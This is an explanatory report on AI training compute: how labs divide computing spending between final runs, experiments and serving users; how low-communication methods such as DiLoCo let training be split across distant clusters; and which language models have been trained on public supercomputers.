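OpenAI's final training run for GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. If the two runs lasted about as long, the GPT-5 run needed at most 100,000 H100-equivalents. That is a third of the 300,000 that the largest site, Amazon's New Carlisle campus, had reached by June 2025.

Epoch AI attributed the smaller GPT-5 run partly to market pressure, because a larger run would have delayed the release. It expected OpenAI to find productive ways to scale up the later stages of training and to use more compute again for GPT-6.

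The largest site has doubled in size about every seven months since August 2024, growing by a factor of 3.3 a year. Colossus 2, with an estimated 1.475 million H100-equivalents in late 2026, could do about 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilisation and 8-bit precision, if all its chips could work together. That is about 260 times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Even a run on a tenth of the site would reach 10²⁷ FLOP, or 26 times as much as Llama 3.1 405B. However, a site's capacity is weak evidence of the size of the largest runs of 2026, since GPT-5 needed less training compute than its predecessor at a time when sites were growing quickly.

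### What the rest of the computing does

Company accounts also indicate how much computing goes to final training runs, which directly produce released models. Most of the figures are in dollars because developers report their spending more often than the number of chips each activity uses.

OpenAI's spending in 2024 is the best-studied case. Epoch AI based its breakdown on reports in *The Information* and *The New York Times* about documents OpenAI had shown to investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research, a cost OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and counted $2 billion. Because nobody outside the company knows how it separates research from training, Epoch AI combined them into $5 billion for research and development (R&D).

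Only about $500 million of that went to final training runs, probably most of it for GPT-4.5. Using the middle of Epoch AI's ranges, about 63,000 chips for about 120 days at about $2.10 per chip-hour, GPT-4.5's final run cost roughly $390 million. Even if the money for final runs all came out of the $3 billion that OpenAI called training, it was only about a sixth of that $3 billion.

The investor documents date from September 2024, so the last quarter was a projection. The inference figure presumably also leaves out the computing Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products.

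Other companies have since provided comparable figures. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) covers two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their R&D computing costs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Epoch AI used reporting by *The Information* for Anthropic's 2025 figures, and *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) covers the company's first half of 2026.

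| Developer | Period | Computing for R&D | Computing to serve users | Final runs as a share of R&D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 9.6% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | about half | about half | no estimate |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | no estimate |
| Anthropic | first half of 2026 | most of $8.9 billion | less than a third | no estimate |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | not covered | 22.6% |
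| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | not covered | 12.3% |

The final-run shares are estimates with wide margins. Denain and Wu worked out the compute used to train each released model, then converted it into dollars using assumed utilisation and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's final training cost. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%, with a 90% interval of 6–24%, but that figure is too low because the R&D total still includes the cost of developing them.

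The shares also measure spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending, because developers keep their chips busy during a final run, whereas experiments involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs.

Even so, final runs took less than a quarter of the R&D computing budget at all three companies, although OpenAI's budget was more than twenty times the size of either of the others. Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can copy methods that others have tested. MiniMax fits that expectation and Z.ai doesn't, but three companies are too few to settle the question.

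#### Experiments and reinforcement learning

Most of the R&D computing goes to work that comes before a final run or never leads to one. Developers test ideas in small models, then in larger ones, to see which still work at larger scale. They use existing models to generate training data for new ones. They also do trial runs to reduce the risk that the final run will fail, and they train some models they never release.

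In his exchange with Hanson, Moravec used a simple model in which the price of computing power halves every year. A thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would have machines powerful enough for human-level AI in year 20. Firing all but ten of them and giving each of the ten a supercomputer costing $10 million a year would move that date up to year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time. Companies face a similar choice today when they divide their chips between one very large run and many experiments. A larger final run would help little if the developer hadn't learned from experiments how to set it up.

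Reinforcement learning involves running the model as well as training it, because the model has to write out its attempts at each task. Writing text uses chips less efficiently than ordinary training does. Denain and Wu assumed utilisation of 15–35% for ordinary training but 20% or less for reinforcement learning. If utilisation were 25% for ordinary training and 10% for reinforcement learning, for example, the same number of FLOP would take two and a half times as many chip-hours in reinforcement learning. A final run with a lot of reinforcement learning can therefore occupy more of a site than you would expect from its FLOP total.

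#### Serving users

The share of computing spending that goes to serving users changes from year to year. At OpenAI, it rose from about a quarter in 2024 to about half in 2025, when its products had around a billion users. R&D spending still grew, to a projected $9 billion.

The estimates put serving at about 40% of Anthropic's total in 2025 and less than a third in the first half of 2026. The drop may not be real, because Epoch AI derived the first figure from the company's reported revenue and profit margin, while the second comes from Downing's account of a filing that breaks down the bill directly. Total spending clearly grew very fast, since Anthropic's bill for six months of 2026 exceeded the $6.8 billion estimated for all of 2025.

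#### Shares of spending and shares of a site

OpenAI's final runs took about 10% of its R&D computing budget, and the largest runs needed about 10% of the largest machines. The similarity is a coincidence, since the first figure is a share of one company's spending over a year and the second is a share of a machine at one time. A run that used an entire site for 100 days would account for only 27% of the site's computing that year.

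Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 386,000 at the end of 2024, which implies about 200,000 in mid-2024 if growth was steady. The GPT-4.5 training run used 40,000 to 100,000 chips, or between a fifth and a half of OpenAI's total, for several months. But final training runs accounted for only about 7% of the company's computing spending that year.

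By the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic used the largest data centre at that time, New Carlisle, which had 470,000. OpenAI's computing was therefore spread over many sites, each with no more than about a quarter of its total.

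## Can several smaller clusters do the work of one large one?

Yes, if one company runs the clusters and joins them with enough optical fibre. Google has split training runs between buildings and between data centres. Clusters with slower links can also share a run if they exchange updates less often. In experiments with models of up to about 10 billion parameters, this method worked nearly as well as ordinary training, but nobody has publicly shown that it works at frontier scale. The largest known run over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute of a leading 2025 model.

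### How developers spread a run over chips

A training run repeats the same step hundreds of thousands of times. In each step, the software uses a batch of text to calculate a gradient, the list of corrections to the model's parameters. Developers divide this work among chips in three main ways, and large runs usually combine them.

Tensor parallelism splits individual matrix multiplications across several chips. Each chip uses its slice of the matrix to compute part of the answer, and the chips have to combine their parts before the calculation can continue. In the standard scheme this happens about four times per layer in every step, twice in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass, so a model with 100 layers needs about 400 exchanges per step. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through fibre, so exchanges over that distance would add at least two seconds to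 every step, even if the cable could carry unlimited data. Developers therefore use tensor parallelism only within small groups of chips that have the fastest links.

Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a few consecutive layers. A group sends its intermediate results for each token to the group that holds the next layers, and the corrections return the same way in the backward pass. Data cross the network only at these handoffs between groups, so slower links are enough. The main drawback is that groups may sit idle while they wait for data from neighbouring groups.

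Data parallelism gives each group a complete copy of the model and a different part of the batch. The groups average their gradients and make the same adjustment to their copies, so the copies stay identical. Because the groups communicate only once per step, this is the natural method for distant sites, but each exchange is very large.

### How long an exchange takes

Suppose two sites each hold a copy of a model with a trillion parameters. The gradient has one number per parameter, and each number takes 2 bytes:

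10¹² × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits

1.6 × 10¹³ bits ÷ 10¹² bits per second = 16 seconds

One exchange takes 16 seconds over a 1-terabit-per-second link. If each step takes five seconds of computation and the chips then wait for the exchange, they compute for only five of every 21 seconds.

A faster link shortens the delay. At 64 terabits per second, the exchange takes a quarter of a second, which adds only 5% to each step. Developers can also avoid part of the delay by sending the gradient for some layers while the chips are still calculating the rest.

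The other solution is to exchange updates less often. If the sites communicate once every 500 steps, they compute for 2,500 seconds and then spend 16 seconds on the exchange, which lengthens training by 0.6%. The average traffic falls from 3.2 terabits per second to 6.4 gigabits per second. However, the two copies of the model learn from different text and drift apart between exchanges, so the final model may be worse.

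Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines the first solution through a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run at 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined in a ring by 4,800 km of fibre. The run would train a model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active for each token, using 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP over 100 days.

The time available for each exchange depends on the batch size. Larger batches mean fewer steps, but above a certain size they bring little extra benefit. Epoch AI extrapolated from published results to put this limit at 1.1 billion tokens, which gives 1.8 million steps of about 4.8 seconds each. Sending the gradient at 6 petabits (6,000 terabits) per second takes about 190 milliseconds, and the signal takes another 24 milliseconds to travel around the ring. Even if none of this overlapped with computation, it would add at most five days to the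 run.

Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. Yet the whole network would cost about $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the data centre buildings and $150 billion for the servers.

The example assumes that the chips within each site already work together efficiently, which may be the harder problem. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that runs of up to three months stop being efficient above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, less than half the size of the hypothetical run. Beyond that point, moving data takes up a growing share of the time. This limit would also affect a single giant campus, so it is not a reason to prefer one site over several.

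### Exchanging updates less often

The best-known way to exchange updates less often is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted it from federated learning, a family of methods for training one model on many separate devices. It works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for *H* steps, without contacting the others.
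3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the old shared ones, and the sites average these differences.
4. The software uses the average to update the shared model, and every site continues from the result.

With *M* sites, shared parameters θ and site parameters θₘ, the average difference is:

Δ = (1/*M*) × Σ (θ − θₘ)

DiLoCo treats Δ as if it were a gradient and applies momentum, which carries part of the earlier updates into the new one. The researchers found that this worked much better than subtracting Δ from θ, which would just average the copies.

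In DiLoCo's main experiment, eight groups of chips trained a model of 150 million parameters and communicated once every 500 steps. The model performed slightly better than one trained by ordinary data parallelism with the same amount of computation. Communicating every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by only 2.9%. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024), an independent replication, got nearly the same result as ordinary training and also ran the method on machines in three countries at once.

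DiLoCo reduces the total traffic, but the sites still send everything in one burst and wait for it to arrive. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) has the sites send a few layers at a time, keep training while the data travel, and compress each number to 4 bits. For a model with a billion parameters trained on 250 billion tokens, these changes cut the data exchanged from 4,418 terabytes to 11. Over a link of 1 gigabit per second, training would take about nine hours instead of 1,097.

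*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) then tested how the method's performance changes with model size. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for sites to wait for one another.

The table compares these methods with ordinary data-parallel training. Lower perplexity and loss are better, and higher benchmark scores are better.

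| Experiment | Parameters | Copies of the model | Low-communication result | Ordinary result | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 150 million | 8 | perplexity 15.02 | 15.30 | 500 times fewer exchanges |
| *OpenDiLoCo* | 150 million | 8 | perplexity 13.73 | 13.68 | 500 times fewer exchanges |
| Streaming DiLoCo | 1 billion | 2 | loss 2.45 | 2.45 | 400 times less data |
| Charles and colleagues | 10 billion | 2 | loss 2.086 | 2.090 | over 100 times less data |
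| Charles and colleagues | 10 billion | 4 | loss 2.096 | 2.090 | over 100 times less data |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 5 billion | 8 | 69.8% on text benchmarks | 70.1% | about 100 times less bandwidth |

Quality falls as the number of copies grows. With eight copies, Charles and colleagues measured a loss 3.9% higher than ordinary training for a model of 35 million parameters and 1.1% higher for one of 2.4 billion. They concluded that DiLoCo improves relative to ordinary training as models get larger, but the evidence is weaker above 2.4 billion parameters. Their fitted curves imply that training with four copies should overtake ordinary training at roughly 4 billion parameters, yet at 10 billion it was still 0.29% worse. They chose the settings for their largest models by extrapolating rather than testing many options, which may explain some of the shortfall.

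A loss 0.29% higher is a small penalty that about 6% more compute would make up for, based on the study's curve for ordinary training. The penalty matters more for projects that would combine thousands of small machines. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that going from one copy to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the training compute. If the trend continued, 10,000 copies would need six times as much compute as a single cluster to reach the same quality.

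### Failures and mismatched chips

When all the chips in a run have to stay synchronized, one failure can stop them all. Decoupled DiLoCo divides the chips into groups that train independently and send updates to a central program. That program can continue with an update from just one group, though it waits briefly for more. It gives more weight to updates from groups that have processed more text.

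*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, or one failure every 26 seconds across the system. With the chips split into eight groups, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work. Ordinary training spent 58%, even with software that lets the remaining chips carry on after a failure. The real experiments used only thousands of chips, so the figures for 1.2 million depend on how realistic the simulated failures are.

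When the researchers combined two kinds of TPU that ran at different speeds, the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6% to 25.7% without the brief wait. With the wait, the score was 37.0% and no chips sat idle. A company could therefore add older chips to a run without slowing down the newer ones.

According to *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google has also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2–5 gigabits per second. This was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation would have been, and links of that speed are fairly easy to get between existing data centres. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) loosens the coordination by letting the copies differ slightly after each exchange, which reduces waiting further.

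All these experiments are tiny by frontier standards. Training the 5-billion-parameter model in the table on a trillion tokens took about 3 × 10²² FLOP. Training xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI described in 2025 as the largest run so far, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 17,000 times as much.

### Training over the internet

Low-communication methods are useful to two groups. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own clusters from communities that train a model over the internet with no central point of control. Communities have much slower links. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second, and Epoch AI calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 at that speed with ordinary data parallelism would take 5,000 years.

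The largest published internet run appears to be *Covenant-72B* (2026), a model with 72 billion parameters that anyone with suitable hardware could help to train. The method, which *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) describes, combines infrequent exchanges with compressed updates. The model trained on about a trillion tokens:

6 × 7.2 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² ≈ 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP

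That is about seven times the compute of INTELLECT-1, an internet-trained model with 10 billion parameters, but about 90 times less than Llama 3.1 405B and 1,200 times less than Grok 4. The gap to the largest runs of late 2026 is probably wider. *Covenant-72B* reports that its run exceeded existing ones in both model size and compute, but the record is slightly uncertain because Epoch AI puts the largest earlier internet runs at up to 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

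The model performs respectably for the compute used. It scored 61% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 33% for INTELLECT-1. The model's developers consider it broadly competitive with models of similar size trained on ordinary clusters, but those models include LLaMA-2, which Meta released in 2023.

The compute used for training runs over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs. Epoch AI still doubts that internet runs will catch up this decade, mainly because volunteers and small companies are unlikely to assemble enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at its peak. At that speed, it would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly half the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

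### What companies have done

Google has the clearest record of splitting frontier training runs. It trained its first Gemini model in more than one data centre, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, though the number of sites and the distances between them are not public. For Gemini 2.5, Google used data parallelism to divide the work among several nearby buildings. Epoch AI suspects there were two to four buildings, perhaps all on one campus in New Albany, Ohio. Buildings that close together could count as a single data centre in Epoch AI's records, so this run is weak evidence about training over long distances.

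OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4.5 at several sites too, but there is little public evidence of this, and Epoch AI's estimate assigns the run to Microsoft's site in Goodyear, Arizona. If OpenAI did split the run, it may have used only some of Goodyear's 40,000 to 100,000 chips.

The best public long-distance test is one from 2025, in which NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centres 1,000 km apart. AIgazine's *Decentralized AI Training*, citing NVIDIA's developer blog, reports that the two sites kept over 96% of the normal training speed. This shows that a large model can train efficiently across two sites that far apart, but not how well a frontier run would work across a dozen.

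Microsoft has been the most open about its plans. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of its cloud business, expects power grid limits to force companies to train across several sites. In Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Azure CTO claims distribution of AI training is needed*, he suggests that these sites would have to be fairly close together. Microsoft's later plans are more ambitious, with a network of large data centres, including its Fairwater site in Wisconsin, "to enable large-scale distributed training across multiple, geographically diverse Azure regions". Transformer quotes Dylan Patel, founder of the research company SemiAnalysis, saying Microsoft has signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres. That is about 25 times the cost of the network in Epoch AI's 23-site example, so Microsoft is presumably building for much more than one training run.

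Linking sites could greatly increase the computing power available for one training run. In mid-2026, Epoch AI put Microsoft's Fairwater sites at about 740,000 H100-equivalents in Atlanta and about 450,000 in Wisconsin. Together they would have exceeded Colossus 2, the largest single site at that time. Google's four campuses in and around Omaha and Lincoln, Nebraska, had about 510,000 H100-equivalents in total, though the largest had only about 160,000. These totals are theoretical capacity, and neither company has said that a single run used all of it.

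### Reinforcement learning across sites

Reinforcement learning is easier to split across clusters than pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Many copies of the model can attempt tasks without communicating with one another, so only the chips that update the model need to exchange gradients.

The attempts contain little data. An answer of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes, so 50 million of them would add up to the 2 terabytes sent in a single gradient exchange for a trillion-parameter model.

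The sites that generate the attempts need regular updates to the model, and each full update is as large as the model itself. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, these sites keep working while an update is in transit, using a version that is often two to five updates old. This works as long as the old version still behaves much like the current one.

The developer Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2, which Epoch AI called the largest decentralised reinforcement learning run as of December 2025. More than 800 machines generated attempts for a 32-billion-parameter model. These machines used about four times as much compute as those that adjusted the model, partly because the system discarded groups of attempts that contained nothing to learn from. Most of the work could therefore run on poorly connected hardware. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2's larger successor, INTELLECT-3,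 in a centralised setting.

### Will companies split more of their runs?

Electricity is the main reason to expect more training to be split across clusters. Pilz and colleagues consider power the main obstacle to further growth. They project that if past trends continue, the leading AI machine will need 9 gigawatts by June 2030, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* forecasts 4–16 gigawatts for the largest runs by 2030.

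That much power is hard to find in one place. Among the American gas plants that Epoch AI examined, the most spare capacity at any one site was about 800 megawatts. Even the highest-capacity transmission lines in the United States carry only 6–7 gigawatts over long distances. Requests to connect 200 megawatts or more to the grid take over 55 months to process. Utilities also prefer several smaller customers in different regions, because they could replace one more easily if an AI company went bankrupt. A study that Epoch AI cites found that there would be 76 gigawatts of spare capacity across the American grid if data centres cut their use for about 22 hours a year.

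Splitting a run also has drawbacks, though the cost of fibre is one of the smaller ones. Long-distance links can fail, engineers have to coordinate software and backups across sites, and the company needs permits and skilled workers at each site. A single campus is also safer if training methods change, because it can run any method that works across several sites, while a new method that needs more communication might work only on one campus.

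Companies have also kept building larger campuses, and the record for a single site has been doubling about every seven months. Crusoe, which builds data centres, says its planned 1.8-gigawatt campus in Wyoming could grow to 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI expects companies to choose single sites where they can get the power, and to split training runs mainly above 10 gigawatts. Splitting will probably become common sooner in reinforcement learning, because a company can use the chips it already has at other sites without building a petabit network between them.

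## Which AI models have been trained on public supercomputers?

Researchers have used public supercomputers to train complete language models, including BLOOM in France, Fugaku-LLM in Japan, Apertus in Switzerland and Prelude 9B in Italy. None of them was a frontier model. Apertus used the most training compute of the four, at 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but xAI's Grok 4, from the same year, used about 74 times as much. American researchers have also run models with up to a trillion parameters on public machines, but only in short tests that produced no finished model.

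### Complete training runs

The table covers five models from Europe, Japan and the United States. The Apertus team published its own FLOP estimate, and the other estimates come from the formula 6 × parameters × tokens. The last column shows how many times more compute a very large company run used. The company runs are Google's PaLM for 2022, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for 2024, and Grok 4 for 2025 and 2026. PaLM has 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, which gives about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Because Grok 4 is from 2025, the ratios for the 2026 models are probably too low.

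| Model | Machine | Chips | Share of machine | Duration | Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | Company run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | Jean Zay, France | 384 GPUs | — | 3.5 months | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10²³ | PaLM: 6.5 times as much |
| Fugaku-LLM (2024) | Fugaku, Japan | 13,824 CPUs | 8.7% | — | 13 billion | 380 billion | 3.0 × 10²² | Llama 3.1 405B: 1,300 times |
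| Apertus 70B (2025) | Alps, Switzerland | up to 4,096 GPUs | 38% | about 3 months | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | Grok 4: 74 times |
| Mula-7B-A1B (2026) | Aurora, United States | 1,536 GPUs | 2.4% | — | 6.9 billion (1.3 billion active) | 4 trillion | 3.1 × 10²² | Grok 4: 16,000 times |
| Prelude 9B (2026) | Leonardo, Italy | 1,024 GPUs | — | — | 9 billion | about 10 trillion | 5.4 × 10²³ | Grok 4: 930 times |

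BLOOM, which has about as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3, came closest to what companies were doing at the time. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the final training run caused about 37% of the project's carbon emissions from computing, and other work, such as intermediate training runs and evaluation, caused the rest. Companies also spend most of their computing budgets on work other than final training runs.

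Fugaku-LLM's training used 13,824 processors, less than a tenth of the Fugaku supercomputer's total. The Next Platform's *Japan Gets An LLM Compliments Of Fujitsu And RIKEN* (2024) suggested that the whole machine could train a model with perhaps 150 billion parameters on 4.37 trillion tokens. Both numbers are about 11.5 times those of Fugaku-LLM, so the run would need about 132 times the computation. With only 11.5 times as many processors, it would take about 11.5 times as long.

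Two complete training runs on Aurora served partly as a test of unfamiliar hardware. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) describes training Mula-1B and Mula-7B-A1B on 3,072 tiles. Each of Aurora's Intel GPUs has two tiles, according to *AERIS* (2025), which describes a weather model trained on the same machine. Mula-7B-A1B averaged 67.0% on nine benchmarks after one pass through its training data. OLMoE, a similar model from the Allen Institute for AI, averaged 68.5% after 1.3 passes through the same data. The close scores are good evidence that the Intel chips and software trained the model correctly.

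Argonne National Laboratory, which hosts Aurora, has its own language model project, AuroraGPT. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *AuroraGPT* reports one complete model, AuroraGPT-7B-2T, trained on 2 trillion tokens. If the model has 7 billion parameters, as its name suggests, training took about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. The project's goals include models with 400 billion parameters or more. Thakur's September 2025 slides, *AuroraGPT*, describe a gradual increase from 7 billion to 70 billion. Argonne's researchers can use AuroraGPT models through an internal service that also runs much larger open models from companies, including Llama 3.1 405B.

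Europe has several other examples. EuroLLM-22B was trained on MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Europe takes another step toward AI sovereignty with the launch of EuroLLM-22B*. Companies use these machines too. Prior Labs develops models for data in tables, and its paper *TabPFN-3* (Hollmann, Hutter and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges computing time on MareNostrum 5 and on LUMI in Finland from EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing programme. Mistral Large, which Pilz and colleagues link to Leonardo, may have had a larger training run than Apertus.

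### How much computing Apertus took

Apertus is the best-documented of these runs, so its numbers can be checked in two ways. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, give 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Their own estimate is 7% higher, probably because it includes computation that the formula omits.

The second check starts from the hardware. With 4,096 GPUs at work, each one processed 723 tokens per second:

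1.5 × 10¹³ ÷ (4,096 × 723) ≈ 5.1 million seconds ≈ 59 days

That makes 5.8 million GPU-hours, close to the 6 million or so that the team reports. The team puts a realistic duration at about 90 days because of failures, restarts and other overheads. Alps's GH200 chips have about the same peak 16-bit speed as an H100, so utilisation was about 33% at full speed, which is normal for a large run, but would average only 21% over 90 days, which is low. Interruptions and overheads would therefore take up about a third of the machine time.

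Using more of Alps would have narrowed the gap with Grok 4 but not closed it. If all 10,752 of its GH200 chips had run at full speed for 100 days, they would have performed about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Training Grok 4 took about 17 times as much.

### Short tests of larger models

A scaling test measures how efficiently a large model runs on many chips. The team stops training after a few steps or a small part of the data, so the model never learns enough to be useful.

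In the best-known test, Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues (2023) ran a trillion-parameter model on Frontier for ten steps (*Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models*). They used up to 3,072 GPUs, about 4% of the machine, counting each half of an AMD MI250X chip as one GPU. The GPUs reached 32% of their peak speed, which is respectable for a model that large.

Ten steps covered about 33 million tokens, assuming 2,048 tokens per sample. The researchers estimated that full training on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the measured speed, 3,072 GPUs would need about 20 years. All of Frontier would need ten months, if it stayed equally efficient and ran no other jobs.

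Training might not stay as efficient on more GPUs, because more GPUs usually need a larger batch, and training can fail if the batch is too large. The largest batch Dash and colleagues knew of in an open model was 16 million tokens, or about 8,000 samples. They also found that GPUs worked much better with at least one sample each. These limits suggest a maximum of about 8,000 GPUs, or roughly a tenth of Frontier. The Apertus team later worked close to these limits, with a batch of 16.8 million tokens in 4,096 samples, one for each GPU.

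Vooturi and colleagues trained three larger Mula models on Aurora, with 20, 100 and 220 billion parameters, but stopped each after only 100 billion tokens. The largest uses 10 billion parameters for each token, so its training took about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, a fifth of the compute used to train the much smaller Mula-7B-A1B on its full 4 trillion tokens. In a separate test, they increased the hardware for the largest model from 384 tiles to 12,288, almost a tenth of Aurora, and kept about 90% of the efficiency.

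Some scientific AI projects get access to a larger share of a machine. *4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling* (2026) reports that about 5,200 of the 5,884 nodes of JUPITER in Germany were available for its weather model, BEAST. JUPITER was still in the last phase of construction, so users may not typically get this much access in normal operation.

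### What went wrong during training

Scaling tests are too short to reveal many of the problems that appear over weeks or months of training. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) gives the fullest account of these problems. Alps serves many kinds of science, and Apertus was the first complete language model project of its size on the machine.

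#### Shared storage and networks

The training text took up 63 terabytes, and thousands of processes read it at once from a file system shared with other projects. Training slowed when those projects read or wrote a lot of data. The speed became much steadier after the team moved the text to solid-state drives.

Work on Apertus also caused trouble for other users. Converting the text into tokens put so much load on the shared storage that it was temporarily less available to everyone else. A check of websites' rules for AI crawlers sent so many requests that internet providers' systems flagged the traffic as a possible attack. If the providers had blocked the centre's addresses, unrelated research projects would have lost access to outside services they needed.

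#### Crashes and hardware failures

Many crashes came from software underlying the training program. One cause was a bug in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Developers had fixed it in 2022, but the newest kernel the centre had approved for Alps still contained it. A fault in an NVIDIA library made large jobs almost certain to crash at startup, although the same code usually worked in small tests. Another fault left copies of files in the GPUs' memory, so training sometimes ran out of space. The centre began checking that at least 90% of a node's GPU memory was free before assigning it a job.

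Failures occurred every few hours during Apertus's training, so the team saved a checkpoint, a copy of the training state, every 250 steps, or about every 24 minutes at full speed. BLOOM trained on far fewer GPUs and lost only one or two a week. These failures caused little delay because the run had spare nodes and saved a checkpoint every three hours. A software bug and a shortage of disk space caused longer delays, stopping the run for five to ten hours at a time.

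Some failures on Aurora were harder to notice because a faulty node could keep running while producing invalid numbers, which would then spread to the whole model and its checkpoints. Vooturi and colleagues' software checks every tile's results, stops the run when it finds such numbers, and restarts it with a spare node. It also keeps two full checkpoints in case a failure happens while it is saving one.

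#### Job time limits

Public supercomputers usually stop each job after a fixed time so that others get a turn. For Apertus, the Swiss centre extended the limit to 48 hours, so a 90-day run would need at least 45 jobs. A few minutes before the limit, the program saved a checkpoint and shut down, and the next job continued from there. The centre also reserved nodes for large jobs, including some spares, to avoid long waits between jobs.

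#### Chips from other manufacturers

Most training software targets NVIDIA chips, but Frontier uses AMD's, Aurora uses Intel's, and Fugaku has only CPUs. Dash and colleagues had to convert NVIDIA-specific code before training on Frontier. They also worked with AMD's developers to get AMD versions of important software packages. One of these, a faster way of relating tokens to one another, increased training speed by up to 30%.

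The AuroraGPT team adapted the design of Meta's Llama 3 to Aurora by resizing the model's inner layers. The Fugaku team had to move a whole deep-learning framework to CPUs. Tokyo Tech (2024) reports that its improvements made computation six times faster and communication three times faster than in earlier work, which made the training time practical.

These differences make it harder to combine public machines, even when fast fibre connects them. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes experiments with a model of only 0.6 billion parameters on Frontier, LUMI and the Dutch machine Snellius. Snellius uses NVIDIA chips, while the other two use AMD's. The three machines also have different rules for outside connections. Frontier's nodes can reach the internet only through an intermediary server, which cuts off the long-lasting connections that the researchers' software was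 designed to use.

### What the models offer

The main advantage of these models is openness. Companies such as Meta let anyone download some of their models but rarely publish the training data. The Apertus team released the finished model, intermediate versions, the training code and the scripts needed to rebuild the data.

The team was also unusually careful about which text it used. It left out web pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, including pages copied before the owner opted out. It also changed the training objective so that the model was less likely to memorise passages and repeat them word for word.

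Apertus was trained on text in 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it was not in English. Hernández-Cano and colleagues say that Alibaba's Qwen3, which covers more languages than most models, covers about a tenth as many. They found Apertus to be the strongest fully open model on multilingual benchmarks, and in several settings it also beat company models whose training data are secret. It did worse than all of those company models on a test of recognising implicitly toxic text.

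Fugaku-LLM had a narrower focus on Japanese, which made up about 60% of its training text, according to Tokyo Tech. Most Japanese companies build their models by training a foreign open model further on Japanese text, so they can't know everything in its original training data. The Fugaku team trained its model from scratch on its own data. Fugaku-LLM scored highest on a Japanese conversation test among open Japanese models trained that way.

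The Allen Institute for AI and a few other organisations also publish their training data, so this kind of openness doesn't require a public supercomputer. But public funding removes much of the commercial reason to keep data secret, and it can pay for work on languages with too few speakers to interest a company.

### The newest models

In 2026, the Swiss AI Initiative released Apertus 1.5, which accepts more than text, can reason and handles longer inputs.

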